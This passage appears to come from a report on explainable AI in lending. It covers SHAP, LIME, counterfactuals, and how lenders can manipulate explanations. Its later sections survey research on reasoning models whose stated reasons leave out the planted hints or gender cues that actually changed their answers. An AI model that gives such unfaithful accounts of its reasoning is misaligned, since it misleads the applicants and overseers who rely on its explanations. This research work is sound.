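All three calculations are correct. In the last row, the postcode gets the same share as debt because someone who knows only the postcode can predict the refusal with certainty, even though the rule never uses it. The explanation has to include the question, because a lender that reported "postcode: one third of the total" without it would seem to be admitting that it used the postcode. According to Günther and colleagues, the most widely used SHAP software mainly computes the second version, because independent averages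 are much easier to estimate than conditional ones.

An applicant also can't learn from Shapley values whether paying off a debt would be enough to get the loan. Suppose a more generous lender refuses only people with both high debt and a short history. If the baseline is an applicant with none of the traits, the increase from 0 to 1 now goes to whichever of the two is added last, so debt and history again get 1/2 each. The attribution is the same under both rules, but paying off the debt would get the applicant the loan under this one and change nothing under the original.

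### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed a different kind of answer in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In the strict form of a counterfactual explanation, the software looks for the smallest change v to the applicant's inputs x that would have led to another decision:

minimise ‖v‖, subject to f(x + v) ≠ f(x)

Here ‖v‖ measures the size of the change. If it counts the inputs changed, the credit refusal has no solution of size 1, and its only solution of size 2 is low debt with a long history. Calling that solution the smallest is a strong claim, because it also rules out every smaller change.

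Practical software usually searches until it finds a similar applicant who gets a different result, which Günther and colleagues call a weak counterfactual. It shows only that one particular set of changes would have worked, not that every change was needed. An applicant who is told, truthfully, "You would have got the loan with low debt, a long history and an address elsewhere" might therefore move house unnecessarily.

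The lender also has to decide how to compare changes of different kinds, such as whether €1,000 less debt is a smaller change than six more months of account history. This choice affects which counterfactual the applicant receives.

### Disagreement between methods

Developers often encounter these differences. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two of them almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen a loan refusal where, according to one method, a past bankruptcy made refusal more likely and, according to another, less likely.

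Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, on tabular data, text and images. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, they used each method to rank the seven inputs by importance, then compared the rankings for all 15 pairs of methods. In 10 of the pairs, the two rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

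Some measures in the study make the methods look more consistent than they are. One is the share of the top five inputs that two methods have in common. There are only seven inputs, so any two lists of five must share at least three. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.6, and two random lists would score about 0.71 on average.

The methods sometimes agree. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both divided the picture into the same regions. The three Shapley calculations show that methods can also disagree without any of them being wrong. Disagreement becomes a problem when people treat the results as answers to the same question.

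People often seem to lack a principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. When SHAP conflicted with another method, they chose SHAP about two thirds of the time. A lender whose staff have a favourite method will at least be consistent, but the method's popularity doesn't show whether it answers the applicant's question.

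One proposed remedy is to train models so that the explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets the developer control how much they disagree. This could help if it leads to simpler models, since Krishna and colleagues found that the methods tend to disagree less on those. But agreement between two methods is not evidence that either describes the decision correctly, and a regulator would lose disagreement as a useful warning sign.

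### Instability

An explanation can also change when someone runs the same method twice. LIME picks its artificial neighbours at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty this adds. In the credit refusal, debt and history both have a true weight of 0.5. With 100 random neighbours, each estimate would typically be off by about 0.05, so each input would rank first in about half of the runs. With 10,000 neighbours, the typical error would fall to 0.005, but the order would still be random. If a lender's letter listed the top-ranked input first, the main reason it gave the applicant would be chosen at random.

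A lender can avoid this particular problem in the credit refusal by running all eight combinations, which gives the same weights every time. For larger models, it can use the same random numbers each time, take more samples and report inputs with nearly equal weights as tied.

Explanations can be unstable across people as well as across runs, so that two almost identical applicants get the same decision but very different explanations. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) calls this a structural consequence of approximating a complex function with a simpler one, and says that no method can correct it. That is probably too strong as a general claim. If the model's behavior changes abruptly between the two applicants, an accurate explanation should change as well. It is hard to tell whether a sudden change comes from the model or from the approximation, and a single explanation isn't enough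 to do so.

### What an attribution does not imply

An input with an attribution of zero can still affect the output, and raising an input with a positive attribution doesn't always raise the output. Suppose a model uses only the number of credit cards a person has, and predicts a 10% risk of default for one card, 20% for two and 30% for three. A third of the population is in each group. An applicant with two cards has a predicted risk of 20%, which equals the average, so the Shapley value for the number of cards is 0, even though one more card would raise the predicted risk by ten percentage points.

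Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalised this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the output and a baseline average, and if the model is a sum of separate effects, one for each input, each input must get the attribution its effect would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up how steeply the output changes on the way from a baseline to the actual input.

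Now suppose someone uses such an attribution to answer a yes-or-no question about how the model responds to small changes in an input, for example whether more income would raise the chance of a loan. Let *sensitivity* be the probability of answering yes when the answer is yes, and *specificity* the probability of answering no when it is no, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that:

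specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and always answering yes scores 1 and 0. No test based on the attribution can do better. The proof uses two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant but differ further away by just enough to have the same attribution.

The theorem applies only when the family of models is flexible enough to contain such pairs, as most neural networks are, and the inputs can take more than a few values. It doesn't apply to the credit refusal. It also describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, varied individual inputs by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the attributions predicted the results. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and two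 methods based on the model's local slope sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images no method did much better than chance.

Attributions can be wrong even for very simple models. Suppose a model has one input x and computes ax² − x, where a is drawn at random from a bell curve. For suitable baselines, attributions at x = 1 have the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single inputs can fail for simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, and recommends attributing outputs to groups of inputs instead. In the credit refusal, giving debt and history one joint share would at least stop the applicant from thinking that each was half of the reason.

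Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question first and then answering it by running the model many times. Someone who wants to know whether a higher income would help can raise the income in the application and check the result.

### How much an explanation reveals about the model

Günther and colleagues asked how much an explanation of one decision reveals about the model. They start with all the models consistent with the decision, then remove those for which the explanation would have been different. They call the explanation *informative* if the remaining set is less complex than the starting set, measured by how well the models in each set can fit random labels.

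In the credit refusal example, three yes-or-no inputs have eight combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Knowing that the lender refused this applicant leaves 128. In a strong counterfactual, low debt and a long history together are the smallest change that would lead to approval. This fixes the result for four more combinations, the three that differ from the applicant in one input and the counterfactual itself, and leaves 8 rules. A weak counterfactual fixes only the counterfactual's own result and leaves 64.

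Thirty yes-or-no inputs have over a billion combinations, and a strong counterfactual involving two changes determines the model's results for just 31 of them besides the applicant's own. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for realistic families of models. SHAP values are not informative if all one knows is that the model is a decision tree, but they are if the tree is known to be small. Counterfactuals are informative only if the model's output can't change too quickly from one applicant to the next.

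They conclude that current explanations of single decisions are "meaningless" unless the developer adds something, such as a guarantee that the model is simple or that the explanation holds for a whole region around the applicant. This is a serious problem for a regulator who wants to know how the lender treats all applicants. It matters less to the individual applicant, who learns something definite from a correct counterfactual even if it reveals nothing about the others.

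*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) similarly concludes that no regulation can demand explanations that are both simpler than some standard and more accurate than an arbitrary limit. If a model is really complicated, a short description of all its behaviour must leave something out. The paper's criticism extends to SR 11-7, the predecessor of SR 26-2, but not to a rule that requires only the main reasons for one refusal.

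### Why these methods cannot show that a decision was wrong

Wachter and colleagues wrote that one purpose of explanations is to help people challenge decisions. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) examined how much the common methods help with this. They assume that a lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and ask what evidence should make it reverse a refusal.

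In their example, LIME's formula suggests that asking for a larger loan made approval more likely. This looks absurd, so the applicant suspects an error. But the formula summarises the model's estimates across a neighbourhood of artificial applicants. Even if more borrowing should always count against an applicant, the formula can only show that some estimates in that neighbourhood are wrong. The model's estimate for this applicant may be right.

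Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. Suppose the software finds a nearly identical applicant who would have got the loan. If both applicants deserve the same decision, the lender is wrong about one of them, but the mistake might be approving the second rather than rejecting the first. A small difference can also justify different decisions, as when a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old want to sign a loan contract.

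Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would justify a reversal, including wrong inputs and relevant information that the model ignored. A wrong input, such as the mistaken debt figure in the previous section, justifies a reversal if correcting it changes the result. To find out whether it does, applicants would need to see their data and try other inputs on the model, which the lender's test page would allow. In the credit refusal, the ignored information could be a signed contract for a much better-paid job.

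The third kind is disagreement among equally good models. A lender could usually have trained many models that fit its data about as well as the one it uses. If 70 out of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 30 accept, at least 30 are wrong, whatever the right answer is. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want lenders to report these numbers. A model picked at random from the set has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. That doesn't mean this particular refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, but a lender that had told the applicant the decision was clear-cut would find that claim hard to defend.

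The common methods can still help someone find such evidence. An applicant who hears that "high debt" counted against them may realise that they have no debt. And if an explanation truthfully reveals that a lender used an unlawful input, the applicant can object to that without showing that they would have repaid. (Freiesleben and colleagues set ethical objections aside.)

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* goes further and says these explanations have "no formal relationship to the reasoning process". This overstates the case, since Shapley values are an exact function of the model's outputs. But many models share the same Shapley values, so refuting one interpretation of those values doesn't refute the model.

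### When the lender chooses the explanation

So far the person running the software has been honest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider what happens when the explainer and the reader have opposed interests. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who demands an explanation for a refused loan may use it against the lender, so the lender has an incentive to give one that nobody can contest.
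2. An explanation helps people trust, challenge or change a decision only if it is true.
3. For a complicated model, there is no single correct way to say how much each input contributed.
4. The lender chooses the explanation method, its settings, the comparison data and the model itself, and each choice can change the explanation.
5. An outsider usually can't show that a reasonable-looking choice was the wrong one.
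6. So the lender can pick the explanation that suits it, and the law's purpose fails.

Most of their evidence concerns the fourth premise. For one person in an income dataset, SHAP gave a lot of weight to age, while a counterfactual method found that capital gains mattered most. On the German credit data, each individual had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. Fewer than half of those that worked for one type of model also worked for another of similar accuracy. In a medical dataset, two models agreed on 94% of patients, but their SHAP values could differ a lot even for those patients.

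Bordt and colleagues trained one model to recognise breast cancer, which it did with 96% accuracy, and trained another on random labels. The two models' SHAP values were hard to tell apart. A doctor who saw only the explanations might not notice that the second model had learned nothing.

A lender can easily hide a problem through its choice of comparison data. If it compares the applicant only with other people in the same postcode, everyone in the comparison has high debt and the rule refuses them all. The average output is then 1, so debt, history and postcode all get a Shapley value of 0. A lender accused of refusing a whole neighbourhood could truthfully report that nothing set this applicant apart from their neighbours.

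A dishonest lender can also design the model so that its explanations look harmless. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) demonstrated such attacks in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Bordt and colleagues explain that the attacks are possible because LIME and SHAP often run the model on artificial people unlike anyone in the real data. The lender can change the model's behaviour for those people without affecting any actual decision.

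A small change to the credit rule is enough. Suppose the lender adds a line to version 4 that grants a loan to anyone with low debt in this applicant's postcode. Nobody there has low debt, so no decision changes. But the usual SHAP calculation moves people with low debt into the postcode, and the new line now grants them loans:

| Inputs fixed at the applicant's values | Average before the new line | Average after |
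|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Postcode | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| History and postcode | 1 | 1/2 |
| Every other combination | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values for debt, history and postcode change from 1/8, 1/8 and 0 to 1/3, 1/12 and −1/6. Debt now looks four times as important as history, and living in the postcode seems to have helped the applicant. The conditional version stays at 1/12 for each input, because it uses only real people and the new line never applies to them. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a rule that uses the postcode from one that doesn't.

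The third premise is the most vulnerable. Bordt and colleagues write that a "true internal reason" does not generally exist for a complicated model. This is convincing for attributions, because dividing credit among inputs that work together always requires a convention. It is much less convincing for counterfactuals, which state how a particular change would have affected the decision. However complicated the rule is, there is a definite answer to whether it would have granted the loan if the applicant had less debt. A lender can still choose the most convenient of 100 true counterfactuals, but if it gives a false one, somebody might test it.

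Bordt and colleagues reply that anyone who can run the model should ignore the lender's explanation and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for finding discrimination, since a lender has no reason to offer explanations that expose it. But the person affected has only one refusal to go on and little time. An explanation that predicts specific results shows them what to test and commits the lender to those predictions.

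### Fixing the method in advance

A regulator could stop lenders from choosing among explanations after seeing the results by requiring one method, one software version and one comparison group for all refusals. This would also make explanations comparable between applicants. Bordt and colleagues accept that good default settings are possible in some cases, such as the size of LIME's neighbourhood.

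They answer that the lender still controls the model and the data. The extra line in version 4 confirms this, because it changes the Shapley values even though the method and comparison group stay the same. An inspector could easily find such a line in a short rule, but in a large model the same effect could result from training choices that look ordinary.

Fixing the explanation method in advance is still worthwhile, because it rules out the easiest kind of manipulation and requires no access to the model. The lender should store the method, its settings and the comparison data in the decision record. But a regulator would have to choose the question that the explanation answers, as well as the software. If it prescribed conditional averages, honest lenders would have to attribute part of their decisions to postcodes that they had never used.

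### Using the tools for debugging

Bordt and colleagues limit their criticism to cases where the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposed interests. They recommend these methods for finding faults in models and for scientific exploration. A developer has no motive to deceive themselves and can test any suspicion straight away. In experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, people used LIME to choose between models and to improve an unreliable one.

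In the credit refusal, the conditional value of 1/12 for the postcode would be a useful clue that the postcode helps predict the outcome. By changing the postcode in a few test applications, the developer would find that the rule doesn't use it. The developer might then look into why everyone in that postcode has high debt.

An attribution can be uninformative even when it is used with good intentions. Developers often debug a model by checking whether it uses inputs it should ignore, and this is one of the two tasks on which Bilodeau and colleagues found SHAP to be close to guessing. A developer who sees a value near zero and skips testing that input could miss the fault.

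### Using a readable model instead

Rudin's more radical reply is to build a readable model from the start. She mainly objects that a separate explanation can't be entirely faithful to the original model, because it would then equal that model and nobody would need the original. With a readable model, the rule that led to the credit refusal is itself the explanation, so the lender has no approximation to choose.

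Bordt and colleagues' experiments were not about whether readable models lose accuracy, but they include some figures that bear on that dispute:

| Dataset | Simpler model | More complex model |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 74% (logistic regression) | 76% (boosted trees) |
| Diabetes | 71% (linear regression) | 74% (random forest) |

These small gaps fit Rudin's view that the trade-off is a myth, but the German credit dataset contains only 1,000 people. If 200 of them formed the test set, a gap of two percentage points would be four people, which could easily be chance. A real gap of that size would matter to a bank, because it would mean 2,000 extra mistakes for every 100,000 applications. A lender that measures the gap on its own data therefore needs a test set large enough to detect it. The simpler models in the table are also not automatically readable, since a formula with 20 inputs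 is far over the limit of about seven items.

Readable models also leave some room for manipulation. Lenders still choose the data, the inputs and which of several equally accurate rules to use. Bordt and colleagues knew of no research on readable models when the parties have opposed interests. Even with a model that adds up points, the order of the reasons can depend on the comparison group, as in the Regulation B example in the section on the law. But an applicant who has the table of points can check every comparison, which is impossible with a list of Shapley values from a secret model.

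Rudin's position is the strongest of the three replies for decisions based on an ordinary credit file, because it removes the need for a post-hoc explanation. It is much less useful to a lender whose system reads free text or scanned documents.

### Language models and financial rules

*Position: Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), compares explanation methods with six sets of rules and guidance, including those of the EU, the United States and the UK. Guo, Wu and Yiu conclude that no current method satisfies them for systems based on language models, and that firms' efforts amount to "regulatory compliance theater". Despite the title, this claim does not cover conventional credit scoring.

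One of their arguments is that exact Shapley values can take too long to compute. The calculation requires an average for every possible set of inputs, so the number of averages doubles with each added input. The credit refusal needs 8 averages, and the German credit data needs about a million. A language model's inputs are tokens (words or parts of words), and a prompt of 1,000 tokens would need about 10³⁰¹ averages, which is too many to ever compute.

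This rules out exact values for each token, but the law doesn't require them. A lender could treat the paragraph about debt as one input and the paragraph about account history as another, leaving only a handful of inputs. It could also estimate the values from a sample. Bilodeau and colleagues identified a harder problem, which is that even exact values would not reveal how the model responds to a change.

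Guo and colleagues also report that LIME's rankings vary significantly between runs on the same input. This is an obstacle to using LIME to identify the principal reasons in an American refusal notice, because those reasons must be accurate. Other methods might still identify them, since a lender can remove or replace a fact in the application and run the system again.

The large numbers used to support this warning are weaker evidence than they seem. The 72% of UK financial firms that use AI may not all let a language model make decisions about customers. The more than $5 trillion of outstanding US consumer credit consists of loans that lenders have already made, while most of the notices in question go to people whose applications were refused.

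Guo and colleagues call for major advances in understanding language models or for limits on their use. In credit decisions, a modest limit could be to use the model only to extract the debt and the account's opening date from documents. After the applicant confirmed both, the lender would apply a readable rule to them. A refusal would then follow from two facts the applicant has seen and a rule anyone can run, but someone would still have to check the documents for anything the model missed.

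## Explanations written by language models

Few analysts or board members want to read a list of attributions, so researchers have proposed having a language model turn the numbers into sentences. Anyone who has the attributions can check the sentences against them. A language model can also make the decision itself and give its own reasons, called a *self-explanation*. These reasons come without attributions to check them against, so a tester has to change the application and run the model again.

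### Turning attributions into prose

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system of the first kind for consumer loans. They trained a credit model on a public dataset, averaged its SHAP and LIME attributions for each applicant, and gave the four largest to phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. They also included the applicant's data and the predicted risk in the prompt, and labeled each attribution as one that "increases" or "decreases" risk.

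They then checked the text for one applicant, a 34-year-old who earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a venture. The credit model had predicted a 94% chance of default. The text put this down to the applicant's "age, income, and home ownership status" and said that the venture purpose added to the risk. It reads like something a loan officer might write, but most of it contradicts the attributions:

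| Factor | Attribution | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raises risk (+0.330) | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | Raises risk | Raises risk |
| Venture purpose | Lowers risk (−0.072) | Raises risk |
| Income | Lowers risk (−0.057) | Raises risk |
| Age | Lowers risk (−0.009) | Raises risk |

The text left out the loan amount, which had by far the largest attribution and was an obvious reason for concern because it equalled a full year's income. The text named four factors and reversed the direction of three of them. One of the four, age, wasn't among the four attributions in the prompt.

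Pratama and Tseng suspect that the language model's general beliefs about credit, such as that venture loans are speculative and young borrowers are risky, overrode the numbers. That doesn't explain the mistake about income, because they also list "high income is good" among these beliefs, and it would have led the model to the correct direction. Perhaps the model treated every fact it mentioned as a reason for the high risk.

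They propose three automatic checks on each text before anyone receives it:

- *Membership*: every factor in the text was among the attributions in the prompt.
- *Direction*: the text says that a factor raises or lowers risk only if its attribution does.
- *Coverage*: the text names the factor with the largest attribution.

The text about the venture loan fails all three checks. When that happens, they recommend sending a fixed template instead, in which ordinary software fills in the factors. They say the checks take almost no effort, which is a little optimistic. Comparing directions is easy once the claims in the text have been identified, but software first has to work out that "home ownership status" means renting and that it is presented as counting against the applicant. A lender could have the language model return a list of factors and directions along with the prose, but would then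 have to check that the two match.

One audited failure shows that a careful prompt doesn't guarantee a correct text, but as Pratama and Tseng stress, it doesn't establish a failure rate. The true rate could be one text in three or one in a thousand, and phi-2 is very small by current standards. They suggest running the checks on several hundred cases. A lender should do the same with its own model and prompt before any analyst sees the results.

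A summary for a board can also mislead by implying that a factor affects every applicant in the same direction. In a sample of 100 applicants, the attribution for income had the same sign for only 53. Some of this variation is expected, since a high income can count in someone's favour and a low one against them. But a board paper that described income as raising risk, or as lowering it, would be wrong about half of the time for these applicants.

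### Checking one sentence about the credit refusal

Suppose a language model receives one of the sets of Shapley values for the credit refusal, in which debt and account history each get 1/2 and the postcode gets 0. It writes:

> We refused your application mainly because of your high debt, and your postcode also counted against you.

The table applies the three checks, and adds one for proportions:

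| Check | What the software finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The postcode has no share in the refusal | Fail |
| Direction | Correct for debt, wrong for the postcode | Fail |
| Coverage | Account history has a joint largest share but is missing | Fail |
| Proportions | "Mainly" is wrong, because debt and history have equal shares | Fail |

The software rejects the sentence, and the language model writes another: "Your high debt and your short account history each accounted for half of our refusal." This passes every check, but it could still persuade the applicant that paying off the debt would get them halfway to a loan. The checks miss this because Shapley values don't show whether paying off the debt would be enough. To find out, the lender has to run the rule with the debt lowered.

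The lender doesn't need a language model for a rule this small. Only three combinations of debt and history lead to a refusal, so an employee can write a letter for each and check them once.

### Text that matches the wrong numbers

Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, tested the prose more thoroughly, though in education rather than credit. They had a statistical model that estimated how much an advanced maths course would raise each American student's chance of going to a four-year college. They trained a language model with about 2 billion parameters to imitate it. For each student, the language model produced an estimate, a list of contributions to it, a paragraph of explanation and a recommendation. Their audit has four layers:

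1. The contributions add up to the estimate, and every number in the paragraph comes from the list.
2. The paragraph cites factors that really mattered to the original model.
3. The recommendation agrees with the original model.
4. The language model doesn't recommend the course to students whom it would harm.

On 1,834 students whom the language model had not seen in training, the results were:

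| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Paragraphs that passed the audit of the text | 98.8% |
| Students for whom both models put the same factor first | 81% |
| Students for whom both models made the same recommendation | 98.1% |
| Students advised against the course by the original model, and also by the language model | 0 of 34 |

The language model recommended the course to every student. It agreed with the original model 98.1% of the time only because the original model recommended the course to 98.1% of students. The 98.8% is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because it comes from comparing the paragraph with a list that the same language model wrote.

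Pan and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true effects. In one, nearly everyone benefited from the treatment, and the language model recommended it to everyone it would harm, yet 99.8% of its paragraphs passed the audit. Most of the error came from the statistical model it had imitated, which already recommended the treatment to 93% of those people. The prose was equally fluent whether the numbers behind it were right or wrong. A lender that uses such an audit should therefore report separate results for the statistical model, the language model's recommendations and the text, since a high pass rate for the text can hide a complete failure on a few unusual applicants.

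A written explanation can also mislead when the attributions are correct. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, an earlier default ranked sixteenth out of 17 inputs because the loan grade already reflected it. A letter based on these attributions would probably give the grade as the reason and leave out the default, even though the applicant would find the default far more useful to know about.

### Planting a hint

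A language model that makes a decision may give its reasons afterwards or write them out first. Developers train *reasoning models* to write out their reasoning at length before answering. The model produces this written reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, in the same way as any other text, although it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer.

The usual test plants something in the input that should make no difference. Suppose a lender has a language model decide on loans, and it normally grants one to a certain applicant with low debt and a long account history. The tester then:

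1. adds a note to the file saying that a colleague expects a refusal
2. runs the application again
3. if the model now refuses, looks for the note in its stated reasons.

If the model refuses the application and writes only that the applicant's income looks unstable, its explanation leaves out the hint that changed its answer. The model's *disclosure rate* is the share of changed answers for which it mentions the hint.

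Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found hints, such as an answer from a supposed expert, swayed language models, but the models' explanations never mentioned the hints. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. Young reports disclosure rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking argument is not a sign of honesty.

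Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Young also classified the same texts by three methods and got rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a lender comparing two vendors should ignore small differences between their published figures.

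Where a model discloses the hint also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched 10,506 such cases for keywords. In 55.4%, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer, and in 11.8% it did so in neither. An applicant normally receives only the final answer. If the lender doesn't store the reasoning in the decision record, it loses the better evidence, although a keyword in the reasoning doesn't always mean the model admitted using the hint.

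Asking a model to explain its answer afterwards is a poor substitute for keeping a record of its reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into models' reasoning, such as one about not mentioning Lincoln. The sentences reliably changed the answers, but the models rarely mentioned them when asked to explain those answers.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with cues about which answer someone would prefer. Every model followed the cue without mentioning it more often when the cue came from a software tool than when it came from the user. This result is particularly relevant to lenders because a lender's system gets most of its information from tools, such as the one that fetches a credit report.

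Tests with planted hints are limited because real loan files rarely contain such hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds that newer models increasingly ignore the hints, which leaves little for the tests to measure. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method for making explanations more faithful that gained 35 percentage points in tests with hints but only 2 on ordinary questions.

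### Changing real facts

A tester can instead change facts that belong in the input. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of runs. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

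To measure this for every fact in a question, Matton and colleagues compute two numbers:

- the *effect* of the fact, meaning how far the model's distribution of answers shifts when they change or remove it
- the *mention rate*, meaning how often the explanations say that the fact influenced the answer.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across all the facts, so it is close to 1 if the model mostly cites the facts that matter. Unlike the disclosure rate, it also penalises citing facts that had no effect, so a model that cited every fact in the file would disclose every hint but score poorly.

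On questions from medical licensing exams, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. In a question about a patient with anorexia, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32). Claude's explanations never mentioned it but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. Matton and colleagues used only 30 questions per task, and the uncertainty is so large that the three models could easily rank differently.

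The method would also misjudge the credit refusal. Suppose a language model followed the lender's rule exactly and correctly explained that the applicant had high debt and a short history. Changing either fact alone leaves the refusal in place, so each has a measured effect of zero, and the explanation appears to cite two facts that don't matter. The tester has to change both at once to see that they matter. Matton and colleagues suggest that future work change several facts together to address the related problem of correlated facts.

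Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of experiment for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. For example, in 26 of 30 runs, Google's model Gemma 3 said that a line of code returned numbers from 2 to 9, when it returned 2 to 11. After the system renamed the two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs, which suggests that the names caused the mistake.

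In these investigations, another language model runs 5–15 experiments and then writes the explanation. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, and they treat only the experimental results as facts. A complete investigation costs about $1–2, so a lender that uses a language model could afford one for every refusal that an applicant disputes, and could show the applicant the results as well as the explanation.

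### Explanations that help predict the model

The tests so far look for faults. Mayne and colleagues looked for value, by asking whether a model's explanation of one answer helps a reader predict its answers to similar questions. They measured this as the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

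A gain of 1 means readers who see the explanation predict every answer correctly. A gain of 0 means the explanation doesn't help, and a negative gain means it misleads readers.

In the credit refusal example, six possible applications differ from the applicant's in one or two of the three inputs. The rule refuses five of them and grants only the one with low debt, a long history and the same postcode. A reader who knows only that the lender refused this applicant might expect it to refuse all six, and would be right about five.

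- "Your debt was high and your history was short, and either was enough" lets the reader predict all six. The gain is (6/6 − 5/6) / (1/6) = 1.
- "Your debt was too high" leads the reader to expect a loan in all three cases with low debt, which is wrong for two of them. The reader now gets four right, so the gain is (4/6 − 5/6) / (1/6) = −1.

The second explanation contains no false statement, but a reader would predict better without it.

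Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Five other language models acted as the readers. Every model's explanations helped the readers on average, with gains from 11% to 37%, and the best ones corrected roughly a third of the readers' mistakes. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This advantage is small, but it appeared in all five model families. Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

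These results are compatible with the low disclosure rates, because an explanation can omit a planted hint and still describe how the model usually weighs blood pressure and age. But the results are averages, and an applicant gets only one explanation. For 5–15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five readers predicted the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation was that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

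An explanation can also predict well without giving the true cause. Everyone in the applicant's postcode has high debt, so an explanation based on postcode would predict just as well as the true one, based on debt. Mayne and colleagues drew their similar cases from real data, where such coincidences are common. They leave open whether explanations would stay as useful if a model had a reason to hide something.

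### Reasoning that the model needs

The best argument for trusting written reasoning applies to tasks that a model can't do without it. If a problem needs many steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them, so the text must contain a good part of the computation. The reasoning may be a report the model didn't need to write if it could have answered immediately. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* acknowledges that this distinction may limit its findings, because a model can follow someone's preference without a long calculation.

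Testers can find out how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. As Young recounts, Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and found that its influence on the answer varied a lot between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors, tracks their effect on the rest of the text, and argues that the reasoning's influence depends on the task's difficulty.

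A model can check two facts against the lender's rule without writing anything, so its written reasoning about the credit refusal may have played no part in the decision. Adding up a year of bank statements is harder to do without writing. A lender could take the stored reasoning, change a monthly surplus from €900 to €100, and let the model continue from there. If the model then refuses the loan, the figure mattered. If it still grants the loan, it may have noticed the error, or it may never have relied on the figure.

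Written reasoning can be incomplete even when the model needs it to reach its answer. A model might depend on the sums it writes out and also be stricter with applicants who have foreign names. A bias like that requires no intermediate steps, so it leaves no trace in the arithmetic. In their own 2026 reports, AI developers also don't treat written reasoning as a full account. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found that it often didn't reveal why reasoning models behaved unexpectedly.

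### Why a complete explanation is so hard to prove

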